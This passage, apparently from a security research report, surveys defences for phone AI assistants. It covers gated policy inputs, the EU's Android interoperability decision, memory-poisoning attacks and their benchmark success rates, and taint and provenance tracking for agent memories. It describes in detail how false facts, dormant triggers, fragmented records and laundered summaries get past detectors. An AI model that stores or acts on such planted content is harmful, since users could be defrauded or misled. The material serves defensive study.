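The proposed solution gives the agent and the policy writer, Progent, different inputs. When the software compacts the conversation into a summary, the agent can still read that summary, but Progent works from the user's original messages. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies these messages word for word and seals the complete list in order. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the agent gets an empty policy and can't use any tools.

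The researchers compared this with other arrangements on the same 40 attacked tasks:

| What the policy writer reads | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| All user messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
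| All user messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All user messages, through the gate | User messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

Giving the policy writer only the latest message did almost as well as the gate here. But it would fail in the rent example, because "pay this month's rent" doesn't identify the recipient. Policies based on that message alone left the recipient open in every session. The gate keeps the earlier message containing the landlord's account.

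The one attack that got past the gate also succeeded without compaction, so compaction did not cause it. The gate also withstood all 608 trials of eight kinds of attack designed to forge, replay, reorder or remove messages. Verification took less than half a millisecond per request.

The guarantee covers only what the user has said. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives, the gate can't tell whether the notice is genuine. The gate also treats text that the user pastes into a message as the user's own. The keys must stay where the agent can't reach them. The researchers tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions but have not built it into a product or tested it on a phone.

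OpenAI has made a similar but simpler change in Codex, where a reviewer called Guardian checks the agent's actions against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers altered a saved summary to include a request the user never made, the earlier version approved five of 33 payments to the attacker, and the new version approved none. Even the earlier version was much harder to fool than the modified Progent, so the 91% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of deployed products.

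### Who may supply the assistant?

All of these checks depend on someone first deciding which agents may have system-level access. On Android, Google and the phone makers mostly make that decision. For example, only preinstalled assistants can use Google's framework for operating other apps.

On 16 July 2026, the European Union ordered Google to open this access to rivals under the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 Android features. These include operating apps through the screen, calling functions that apps publish, searching data stored on the phone, and receiving live input from the microphone, camera and screen. Google must provide most of this access in Android 18, by 1 August 2027.

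The Commission's argument is about competition. Around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and Gemini has almost exclusive use of many of these features. A rival that can't read the screen or act in other apps can't offer a comparable assistant, however good its model is. The Bruegel working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) called the intervention in the April draft well targeted because it covers the access points an assistant needs. The Commission also says, in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), that the measures include robust safeguards for privacy and security.

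One safeguard is user consent. Another is certification, which Google may require for five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation and access to stored app data. The conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone. Independent bodies, as well as Google, can certify assistants.

Google says the safeguards are inadequate. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, published on the day of the decision, the company argued that phone makers already vet assistants and that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without that protection. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) give a more detailed objection in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, which 12 outside security specialists co-signed. They point out that live access to the microphone, camera and screen is not among the five features that can require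 certification. They also say that users must be able to bypass certification for the features that do require it, so scammers could talk people into doing so. They warn that indirect prompt injection could make a poorly secured assistant act against its owner.

Live access is a serious concern because a screen can show passcodes and private messages, and consent is a weak safeguard if people approve requests without reading them. But Kleidermacher and Liderman overstate the case when they describe this access as hidden, since the Commission requires the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google.

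They also say that outside certifiers could approve assistants without any oversight by Google. According to a legal analysis of the decision, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), however, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates, and can temporarily suspend an assistant based on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

The analysis, by contrast, criticises the decision for leaving Google with too much control over its competitors. The five features are among the most valuable to a rival assistant, and conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are hard for a regulator to verify. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said a platform owner could not choose which companies benefit from access. Aura's registry would raise the same problem if the company running it also sold an assistant.

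Vetting can keep out malicious and careless developers, but an approved assistant can still be vulnerable to injection. Gemini is Google's own product, and it was still hijacked through a chat notification. Restrictions on what assistants can do, such as Google's limit of six apps per session, would reduce the damage from a hijacking regardless of who made the assistant. They also seem compatible with equal access, provided Gemini has to follow them too.

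Google has appealed to the EU General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The decision requires Google to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027. These should give the first indication of how Google would test whether a rival's assistant resists injection.

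## How does false information enter an agent's memory, and can it be recognised?

A certification test that covers only one conversation could miss an attack that works through memory, because an agent may save a false statement on Monday and not act on it until Friday. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that detectors have the same problem, because one that examines a single turn of a conversation can't observe both the saving of the statement and the later action.

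There is little evidence about phones. SafeBreach got Gemini on Android to save a false name and schedule a daily task, but did not report a success rate. The studies that measured rates used general agents, mostly chat assistants and computer agents such as OpenClaw. Phone agents can have similar memories. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents' memory, describes a long-term memory that turns each interaction, successful or not, into reusable skills and knowledge. Memory probably fails in the same ways on phones, but the rates may differ.

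### From writing to use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the life of a memory with two equations. When an agent processes an input *U*, its memory *M* becomes

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

where *W* is the mechanism that decides what to save. In a later session with a new input *U*′, the agent produces

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

where *R* selects memories and *G* is the model that writes the response. *U* includes any web page or email the agent reads, so a stranger who wrote part of *U* can influence what *W* saves. By the later session the stranger's text has gone from the input, but *R* can bring back what *W* saved from it.

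A memory outlasts the conversation that created it because the software discards the context window but keeps the memory store for later sessions. A false entry can stay there until someone removes it, even if the attacker does nothing more.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- The agent follows an explicit request to remember something, which may come from a web page instead of the user.
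- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- During compaction, the model saves its summary of the conversation. It may treat a claim as important because several documents repeat it.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

In the last three cases the model selects what to save, so hostile text only has to look useful and doesn't need to contain a command. Dash and colleagues add that usually nothing checks the selected text before it enters the store.

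Some systems store text almost word for word, while others extract facts from it, merge entries or link them. Many systems then retrieve the memories closest in meaning to the current request, regardless of how trustworthy they are. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a program that selects memories retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

An agent that retrieves a false memory does not always act on it. When agents had a false memory in their context during a related task, they acted on it 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

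### Facts, instructions, records and schedules

A false fact, such as a wrong account number for the landlord, does harm when the agent uses it to answer a question or complete a task. A planted instruction is meant to change how the agent behaves from then on, for example by making it copy every outgoing invoice to a certain address. The two can be hard to tell apart because an instruction can be worded as a fact, such as a note that the user prefers to skip a security check.

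An attacker can plant a false record of a past task that supposedly went well and included a harmful step. The agent follows this example and repeats the step when a similar task comes up. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes a variant that forges the agent's log of its own decisions. Skills carry an additional risk in agents that refine them automatically. HERMES, one of the agents Dash and colleagues tested, treats each step that runs without an error as validated, so it may build later versions of a skill around the harmful step.

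A scheduled action, such as the daily task that SafeBreach got Gemini to create, runs at a set time without needing a matching request, so a filter on retrieved memories might never check it. Dash and colleagues' six classes of attack don't include scheduled actions, so their results don't show how often agents accept them.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

AgentPoison, published in 2024, placed malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker used an optimisation program to find trigger words that, when included in a request, would make the agent retrieve those examples. According to *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), AgentPoison reported high success even when the malicious examples made up a very small share of the memory. But the attacker needed direct write access to the memory.

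MINJA removed that requirement in 2025. The attacker only sends ordinary queries, which lead the agent to store malicious reasoning as a record of its own work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that both attacks are impractical because the attacker would need the user's credentials to reach either the memory store or the agent. This objection is good for a personal phone but weaker for a company's agent that serves many people from one memory, where the attacker could be another user.

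AgentPoison also depends on exact wording. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that AgentPoison's triggers had a 0% success rate in Mem0, a memory system in which a language model rewrites each entry, because the rewriting removed the optimised text. A plainly worded false statement can keep its meaning when a model rewrites it. The 2026 studies mostly use plain language and assume that the attacker controls only something the agent reads.

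### Two agents and six attacks

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, on a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. After an agent finished a task that exposed it to hostile content, they checked whether its memory contained what the attacker wanted it to store. They then started a new session with a related request and checked whether the response reflected the false entry.

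Their "attack success rate" counts only successful writes to memory. In the table, "used" is the share of successfully stored entries that affected the later session.

| What the hostile content does | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw used it | HERMES stored it | HERMES used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Gives an instruction that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
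| Repeats a claim so that it survives compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| States a false fact that looks worth keeping | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Describes a past task that never happened | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Leads the agent to create a harmful skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both use the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

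HERMES stored direct requests to remember something less often than any other attack. It was more likely to store a false fact, so an attacker gains little by making such a request to HERMES. OpenClaw stored false facts much less often than HERMES did, but it still stored invented past tasks more often than direct requests to remember.

The benchmark placed emails, Slack messages and web pages beside the user's request as blocks of text labelled as untrusted. A real agent would fetch this material through its tools and might get no such warning, so the rates could be higher in practice.

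### False memories in commercial assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models, using an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents and false memories. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. Of the false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

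The surrounding software also mattered. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75% and 46.5% when a separate program managed the memory. It also saved fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

The researchers then combined writing, retrieval and use into one success rate, again with a separate program selecting the memories. For related requests, attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded 41% to 74% of the time, and attacks on agent actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time. For unrelated requests, attacks succeeded no more than 5% of the time on any model. An attacker therefore needs some idea of what the victim will ask about, though a topic as broad as "shopping" or "invoices" may be enough.

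The team also repeated 25 attacks on each of the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They had picked attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but overstate how often a new attack would succeed.

### MemoryDojo follows one instruction through many tasks

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, tests what happens beyond the first session after an injection. It contains 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In most runs, the attacker acts only once, by placing a hostile instruction in the result of one tool call during the first task. Every later task starts with an empty context window, so the agent carries over only what the memory system retrieves.

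The table covers 93 sequences that each stay within one area, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The first figure in each cell is for a basic attack, and the second is for an attack that another model refined for that particular memory system.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks that retrieved hostile content | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Sequences with at least one such task |
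|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | Memory in several layers | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

The systems differed more in what they retrieved than in what they stored. Mem0 stored the basic attack in 61% of sequences, and all the others stored at least part of it in about 98% or more. Graphiti keeps the original text but returns only facts about relations. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, it saved the instruction exactly but returned facts that omitted it.

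Retrieving an attack didn't always lead to harm. In four systems, when the agent retrieved the basic attack during a task, it followed the attack about a quarter of the time. In Letta, refining the attack raised that share from 24% to 64%, although Letta retrieved the refined version only slightly more often.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. In 31 sequences, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But a low rate per task can add up, and with Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, at least one later task went wrong in 45% of runs. A phone assistant used for years would have a full memory, but it would also perform many more later tasks.

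### Persistence and propagation

Hostile content that reappears in a later session may come from the original false entry, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, or from another entry that now contains the same content, which they call propagation. Propagation can happen when an agent acts on a false memory and then saves a record of what it did, or when the memory system rewrites a harmless entry to include the false content.

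Suppose an email leads an agent to save a note that the user wants invoices copied to a certain address. In a later session the agent retrieves the note, copies an invoice to that address and saves a new entry about having done so. Over ten later sessions, the false content comes back in six:

| What the agent retrieves | Sessions | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original note | 3 | 50% |
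| Only the newer entry | 1 | 17% |
| Both | 2 | 33% |

The retrieval rate is 60%. If the agent sends an invoice to the attacker in two of the ten sessions, the attack has affected 20% of later tasks. Hiding the original note from all ten sessions but leaving the newer entry in place would still let the false content into three.

In MemoryDojo, persistence was more common than propagation with the basic attack. Of the sessions that retrieved hostile content, 60% to 82% retrieved only the original entry, 1% to 8% retrieved only a newer entry, and 13% to 32% retrieved both. Refining the attack increased propagation. In A-MEM, 63% of the affected sessions then retrieved at least one entry other than the original.

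MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so old entries aren't copied directly into new ones. The spread it measured came through what the agent wrote and did. A product that saves everything in the context window could spread false content faster.

### Companies have already tried it

Microsoft (2026) found a commercial version of memory poisoning in ordinary email traffic. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources or recommend them in future. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law. Ready-made tools for creating links that carry such prompts were publicly available.

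Most of the prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company. The request arrived as the user's own message, so a defence that trusts user messages but not web pages would have let it through.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Dash and colleagues also list Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among real-world cases, but those reports came from security researchers demonstrating a weakness. Microsoft's findings are better evidence that outsiders are trying to alter people's assistants for gain, but they do not show that these attempts have done serious harm.

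### Detectors and their false alarms

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they apply when an agent writes a memory, reads it or is about to act on it. The most attractive option seems to be inspecting content before the agent saves it, because this would keep the false entry out altogether. Dash and colleagues tested how well four prompt-injection detectors could do this.

| Detector | All attacks detected | Attacks with visible commands or patterns | Attacks that look like ordinary content | Harmless content flagged |
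|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor was clearly the best of the four, but its 1% false-alarm rate is still a problem when attacks are rare. If an agent considers 10,000 possible memories and ten are malicious, PromptArmor would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 100. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks didn't solve this. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 48%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 5%, and PromptArmor got slightly worse on both measures.

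A filter can also appear perfect by rejecting everything. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), no poisoned entry got into memory, but the filter had rejected all 23 candidates, so an agent using it would have learned nothing. The paper reports only two blocked poison queries among the 23.

Specialised detectors have reportedly performed better. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* presents SENTINEL, which analyses the structure of an agent's reasoning records. It reduced attack success to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 harmless records. If those records were representative, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. But SENTINEL's main component looks for forged reasoning, so it may miss a false phone number stored without any reasoning.

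*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) criticises detectors that look for unusual entries, because an attacker can make a false entry look ordinary or plant so many similar ones that they become normal. It adds that signing entries doesn't help if an attacker takes over a plugin with permission to write to memory, because the plugin's false entries will carry valid signatures.

### Harmful alone, harmful together, or harmful later

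In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain why checks made when an agent writes to memory work better against some attacks than others. They ran their benchmark of 1,227 cases on ten models and three kinds of memory, and they divide the attacks into three levels.

At the first level, a record is harmful on its own, such as a false claim that a company's service has moved to an address the attacker controls. At the second level, the attacker spreads the content over several records that each look reasonable. The attacker might write in one record that there are two servers, in another that the newer one is faster, and in a third what its address is. At the third level, a record has no effect until a natural event triggers it. For example, the agent might send a report to an outsider only when it prepares the month-end accounts.

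The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response.

| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful together | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check each new record for consistency | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Have a language model judge each new record | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Prefer reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Combine several defences | 4% | 12% | 14% |

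The consistency check removed 89% of the successful attacks at the first level, 56% at the second and 64% at the third. A record that is harmful alone contains most of the information the checker needs to reject it. To catch fragments that are harmful only in combination, the checker would have to consider sets of records, some of which may not exist yet, and to catch a dormant record it would have to predict the situation in which the agent will use it.

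Gao and colleagues confirmed that fragments work together by removing them and measuring how much the agent's response changed. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes from removing each of two records alone, and Δ₁₂ the change from removing both. Their interaction measure is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

If the records act independently and their effects add up, Ω is 0. If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so all three changes could equal 1 and Ω would also be 1. Ω averaged 0.18 for the second-level attacks, which indicates some interaction but also that many fragments had effects of their own.

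Preferring reliable sources when retrieving memories cut the success rate of attacks split into fragments from 52% to 17%, probably because such an attack often fails if even one fragment is missing. It did almost nothing against single or dormant records.

The language-model judge removed 75% of the dormant attacks, about the same share as at the first level, so they were easier to detect than the theory suggests. A record containing an instruction for the end of the month still includes the harmful action, and a careful reader can object to it in advance. Fragments were harder for both kinds of check to detect.

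None of the defences in the table reduced accuracy on clean tasks by more than about one percentage point. That is encouraging, but accuracy doesn't measure how many harmless new memories a filter rejected.

### A false statement can look exactly like a true one

Karunanidhi tested an even simpler attack on Aegis, his company's own memory system. He took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answers are scattered through long chat histories, and added three false memories for each question. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and a false memory gave the number as 15. The false memories made up 1.2% of the stored material and reduced correct answers from 85% to 30%.

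Aegis screened all 360 false memories before saving them and rejected none. The same screening detected 83% of a set of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen for their suspicious words. (The paper's abstract reports the 83% alongside a 1.5% false-alarm rate that comes from a version without the language-model step, which detected only 62%.) Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter wouldn't help, because the false memory contains no command or odd wording. To reject it, the filter would need to check how many playlists the user has.

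A consistency check could detect that the memory already holds a different number, but it cannot determine which number is correct. People delete playlists, change banks and move house, so a new statement that contradicts an old one may be a legitimate update.

Aegis therefore also considers where a memory came from. It adds a similarity score, with weight *w*ₛ, to a trust score, with weight *w*ₜ, along with some smaller terms. The trust scores of ordinary user memories and untrusted ones differ by 0.7. Other things being equal, a user memory stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

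0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the product's default weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so they usually still ranked first. Accuracy was 32%, barely better than with no defence.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.54 and accuracy to 47.5%. But the new weights excluded almost everything from untrusted sources, true or false. When he labelled the genuine answers as untrusted and removed the attack, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. A phone assistant could easily face this situation, because much of what its owner wants it to remember, such as the address of a party or the date of a delivery, arrives in other people's messages.

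He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material comes from untrusted sources, so that a stranger's text can't crowd out the user's own but is still available when nothing else answers the question. He has not built or tested this. The limit would also work only if every memory kept a correct label of its origin, and an agent can lose that label when it rewrites a stranger's message as its own note.

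## How can taint be followed when the agent rewrites its own notes?

Long before phones had agents, researchers solved much of the problem of keeping an origin label attached to data in ordinary apps. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) modified Android to follow private data through running apps. Their system labelled data that an app obtained from a known source, such as the GPS receiver or the address book. If the app copied the data into another variable, or calculated something from it, the new variable got the label too. Data also kept its label in saved files and in messages between apps. When labelled data left the phone through the network, which was the main sink, TaintDroid recorded what kind of data it was, which app had sent it and where it went.

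The researchers ran 30 popular apps this way and found 105 transmissions of labelled data. They judged 37 clearly legitimate and the other 68, which came from 20 apps, potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14%, but users would hardly have noticed the slowdown in ordinary apps.

Taint tracking works because an app moves data in small steps that the phone can observe. Enck and colleagues admitted one gap, known as an implicit flow. Suppose an app checks whether the user is in Paris and, if so, sends the number 1 to a server. The 1 has no label because it is not a copy of the location, but whoever runs the server now knows the user is in Paris.

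This gap is normal in a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways outside text can affect an agent's actions without leaving a copy. The agent may reword the text until no phrase of the original remains. The text may also change a decision, for example by making the agent call a different tool with arguments that contain none of that text.

Applying TaintDroid's rule inside the model wouldn't help. A model computes each word of its output from everything in its context window, so every word would carry every label in the input. The phone has no simple way to measure how much one input sentence affected the output, and if the model runs in the cloud, the phone has no access to the computation.

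### The least trusted input decides

The safe response is to assume that every input mattered. If an agent produces an output *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

*L*(*y*) = min{*L*(*x*₁), …, *L*(*x*ₙ)}

where *L* is the level of trust and min selects the lowest. A summary of nine notes from the user and one from a stranger is therefore as untrusted as the stranger's note. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, traces the principle to Kenneth Biba's integrity model of 1977, in which low-trust input may not raise the trust of anything else.

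Suppose a message says that the user's landlord has changed banks and gives a new account number. The user asks the agent to summarise the day's messages, and the agent saves a note of the account. Two weeks later, the user asks it to pay £900 in rent.

| Step | What the agent handles | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The new account number | Untrusted, because it came from outside |
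| The agent summarises the messages | The user's request and the message | Untrusted, the lower of the two |
| The agent saves a note | The account number, in the agent's own words | Still untrusted |
| The user asks it to pay the rent | An amount, but no account number | Trusted |
| The agent retrieves the note | The account number | Untrusted, as stored |
| The agent prepares the payment | An amount from the user and a recipient from the note | Amount trusted, recipient untrusted: the payment stops |

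The agent can keep the note and answer questions from it. Only when the untrusted account number reaches the recipient field of a payment does the phone require a trusted source for the number or the user's approval. If the agent had saved the note without a label, it would have treated the number as something it already knew about its owner and sent the £900 to whoever wrote the message.

A taint label records only that outside content may have had an influence, not that the content is false. The note about the landlord's new bank is just as untrusted if the landlord really has changed banks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, similarly separates influence from evidence, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

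The table gives the amount and the recipient separate labels, which prevents one stranger's message from blocking every payment. But this brings back a version of the implicit flow. Suppose the message gives no account number but asks for this month's rent to go to a former flatmate, whom the user once saved as a payee. The flatmate's number comes from the user's own records, so it is labelled trusted, even though the sender chose it. The label would catch this only if it also covered the choice of payee, but then almost anything the agent decided after reading the message would be untrusted.

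### Aura's two tags

Aura, the phone design by Zou and colleagues, tags every memory as verified or tainted. Data is verified if it comes directly from the user or from the system agent's internal state. Everything from outside is tainted, including web pages, the screens of other apps and the clipboard. Aura binds the tag cryptographically to the content, so the tag stays with it in long-term storage. Anything the agent derives from a tainted memory is also tagged as tainted.

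Aura's kernel would pause the rent payment, and the user's approval on the confirmation card would remove the tag and release the payment. Removing a tag by an authorised decision is called declassification. The paper does not specify whether the tag is removed from the stored note or only from the copy used in this payment. If it is removed from the note, one hurried approval would make the attacker's account trusted in every later month.

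Aura's rule prevents untrusted data from reaching a trusted operation, which is "no write-up" in Biba's integrity model. Zou and colleagues call it "No-Write-Down", but in confidentiality models that name refers to a different rule, which prevents a program that holds secret information from writing it somewhere less secret.

Inheritance is the hardest part to enforce. The kernel can pass on a tag only if it can identify which memories the agent used, and the paper doesn't explain how it would do that. The safest solution is to count everything in the agent's context as used. Inheritance would also have to override the verified category, since the system agent's summary of a stranger's message is arguably part of that agent's internal state.

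### Private data needs a separate label

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a modified version of Android that tracks confidentiality taint. When a page, file or message contains private data, such as the user's card number, the system stores the data in a vault and gives the agent a placeholder with the data's type and an identifier. To enter the card number on a form, the agent passes the placeholder to a trusted program, which checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and fills in the field. If the agent asks for a changed version of the data that is still private, such as a reformatted home address, it gets another placeholder.

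AOHP also labels the data in the vault and keeps the labels when the trusted program copies or combines the data. AOHP checks the labels before anything private is displayed, stored or sent. App developers can mark which fields are private. Where they haven't, AOHP relies on cautious detection rules, which could still miss unusual data.

Placeholders avoid much of the difficulty with paraphrase, because a model can't reword a card number it has never seen. They don't work well for hostile messages, since an agent usually has to read a message to summarise it.

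A phone needs both kinds of label because they protect against different mistakes:

| Data | Integrity taint | Confidentiality taint | What the agent could do wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account number in a stranger's message | Yes | No | Pay the wrong person |
| A door code the user dictated | No | Yes | Tell the wrong person |
| A test result in an email from a clinic | Yes | Yes | Act on a forged result, or reveal a real one |
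| A request from the user to set an alarm | No | No | Neither |

In the rent example, AOHP's detection rules might classify the new account number as private because it looks like bank data. The agent would then hold a placeholder for the attacker's number, and the trusted program would enter the real number correctly. The user might still notice, because AOHP requires confirmation for purchases and can show where the data came from. But a rule against leaking private data would not flag the account.

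An integrity check has the opposite weakness, because it can let private data leak when every input is trusted. Suppose the user asks the agent to send their notes about the flat to an estate agent, and the notes include the door code. The check passes because the user wrote the notes and chose the recipient. Only a confidentiality label would stop the code from leaving the phone.

### Labels that end with the session

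Two designs from 2025 apply these ideas to an agent's working context. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to data and checks them when the agent plans a tool call. CaMeL plans its tool calls in advance and separates the user's instructions from the data the agent handles.

Both designs are strongest within a single session. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES loses its labels when a model turns labelled content into a new memory. Louck describes both designs as assuming that the agent's memory is clean. This leaves a way in for the landlord's message, because the agent only saves a note on the first day and retrieves it without a label two weeks later.

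Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study this loss in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. Provenance is the record of where data came from, and laundering happens when an agent's summary of outside content removes that record. For example, an agent might rewrite "A message gave a new account for the landlord" as "The user pays rent to this account". The second version doesn't show its source and appears to have the user's authority.

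The researchers had several open models write memories without telling them to track sources. In scenarios based on the AgentDojo benchmark, 96% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, 99% of them lost their true source, but only 8% of attacks succeeded. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss most of those memories, and another request could still lead the agent to act on them.

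### Keeping the source outside the text

PPMF, the remedy Xu and colleagues propose, stores each memory's source in fields that the model can't write to. It has six levels of trust, from lowest to highest: unknown, outside content, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. Each claim in a memory takes the level of its least trusted source. A trusted tool that reads outside content passes on the lower level, so a note doesn't gain trust by going through the email app.

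Before the agent acts, PPMF looks for the memories that the action is based on. It follows explicit references if there are any, and otherwise matches details such as account numbers, file names and web addresses. If several memories match, it uses the trust level of the least trusted one. Reading requires only the trust level of outside content, and navigation requires that of user history. Payments, password changes and other actions with outside effects require something the user has confirmed.

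The landlord's note would therefore fail the check. An account number that the user had mentioned in an old conversation but never confirmed would also fail, because user history ranks below confirmation, so the user would have to confirm even the correct account once.

In one test, memories written by the larger Qwen2.5-14B led to successful attacks in 28 of 30 cases. A prompt-injection filter made no difference because the summaries no longer looked like injections. A content filter reduced successful attacks to six but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. When the attacks were disguised, it stopped none of the 28 that succeeded without it. With PPMF, no attack succeeded and all 12 legitimate actions went through.

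That result follows closely from the set-up, because PPMF checks for a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate action had and no attack did. The tests in which Xu and colleagues damaged the records are more informative, and they suggest that the gate was roughly as reliable as its records. When 20% of the source information was missing, PPMF still allowed no attacks, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. About 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged, and about 11% succeeded when 10% of risky actions were wrongly marked as less risky.

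Asking a model to infer a text's source from its content could not replace tracking the source. A strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient version let through 98% of attacks.

The paper includes a short proof that outside content can't authorise a high-risk action by itself. The proof holds only if the sources, confirmations and risk levels are correct and PPMF links each action to the right memories. It doesn't cover a series of low-risk actions that together cause harm, or a user who is tricked into confirming an action.

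### Authority that stays with the origin

Louck describes three ways to launder content. The agent can rewrite it as its own note. A trusted tool can repeat it, for example when a banking app displays a payment reference that a stranger typed. Or an attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

When an item enters memory, his design, TMA-NM, uses the channel it came through to decide what it can authorise. Input from the user or an approved tool can justify an action, but outside content and anything derived from it can't. This includes the output of a trusted tool that received outside content as input. A payment to an account whose details came from an outside message requires either two independent trusted sources that confirm the account, or the user's approval of that exact payment. The approval works once and becomes invalid if the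 recipient changes.

A tenant may not have two such sources. The bank could perhaps confirm the account holder's name, but few people have a second official record of their landlord's account, so the phone would usually have to ask the tenant to approve the payment. It would ask again next month, because approving one payment does not make the note trusted. This is safer than removing a tag permanently, but users would see more prompts.

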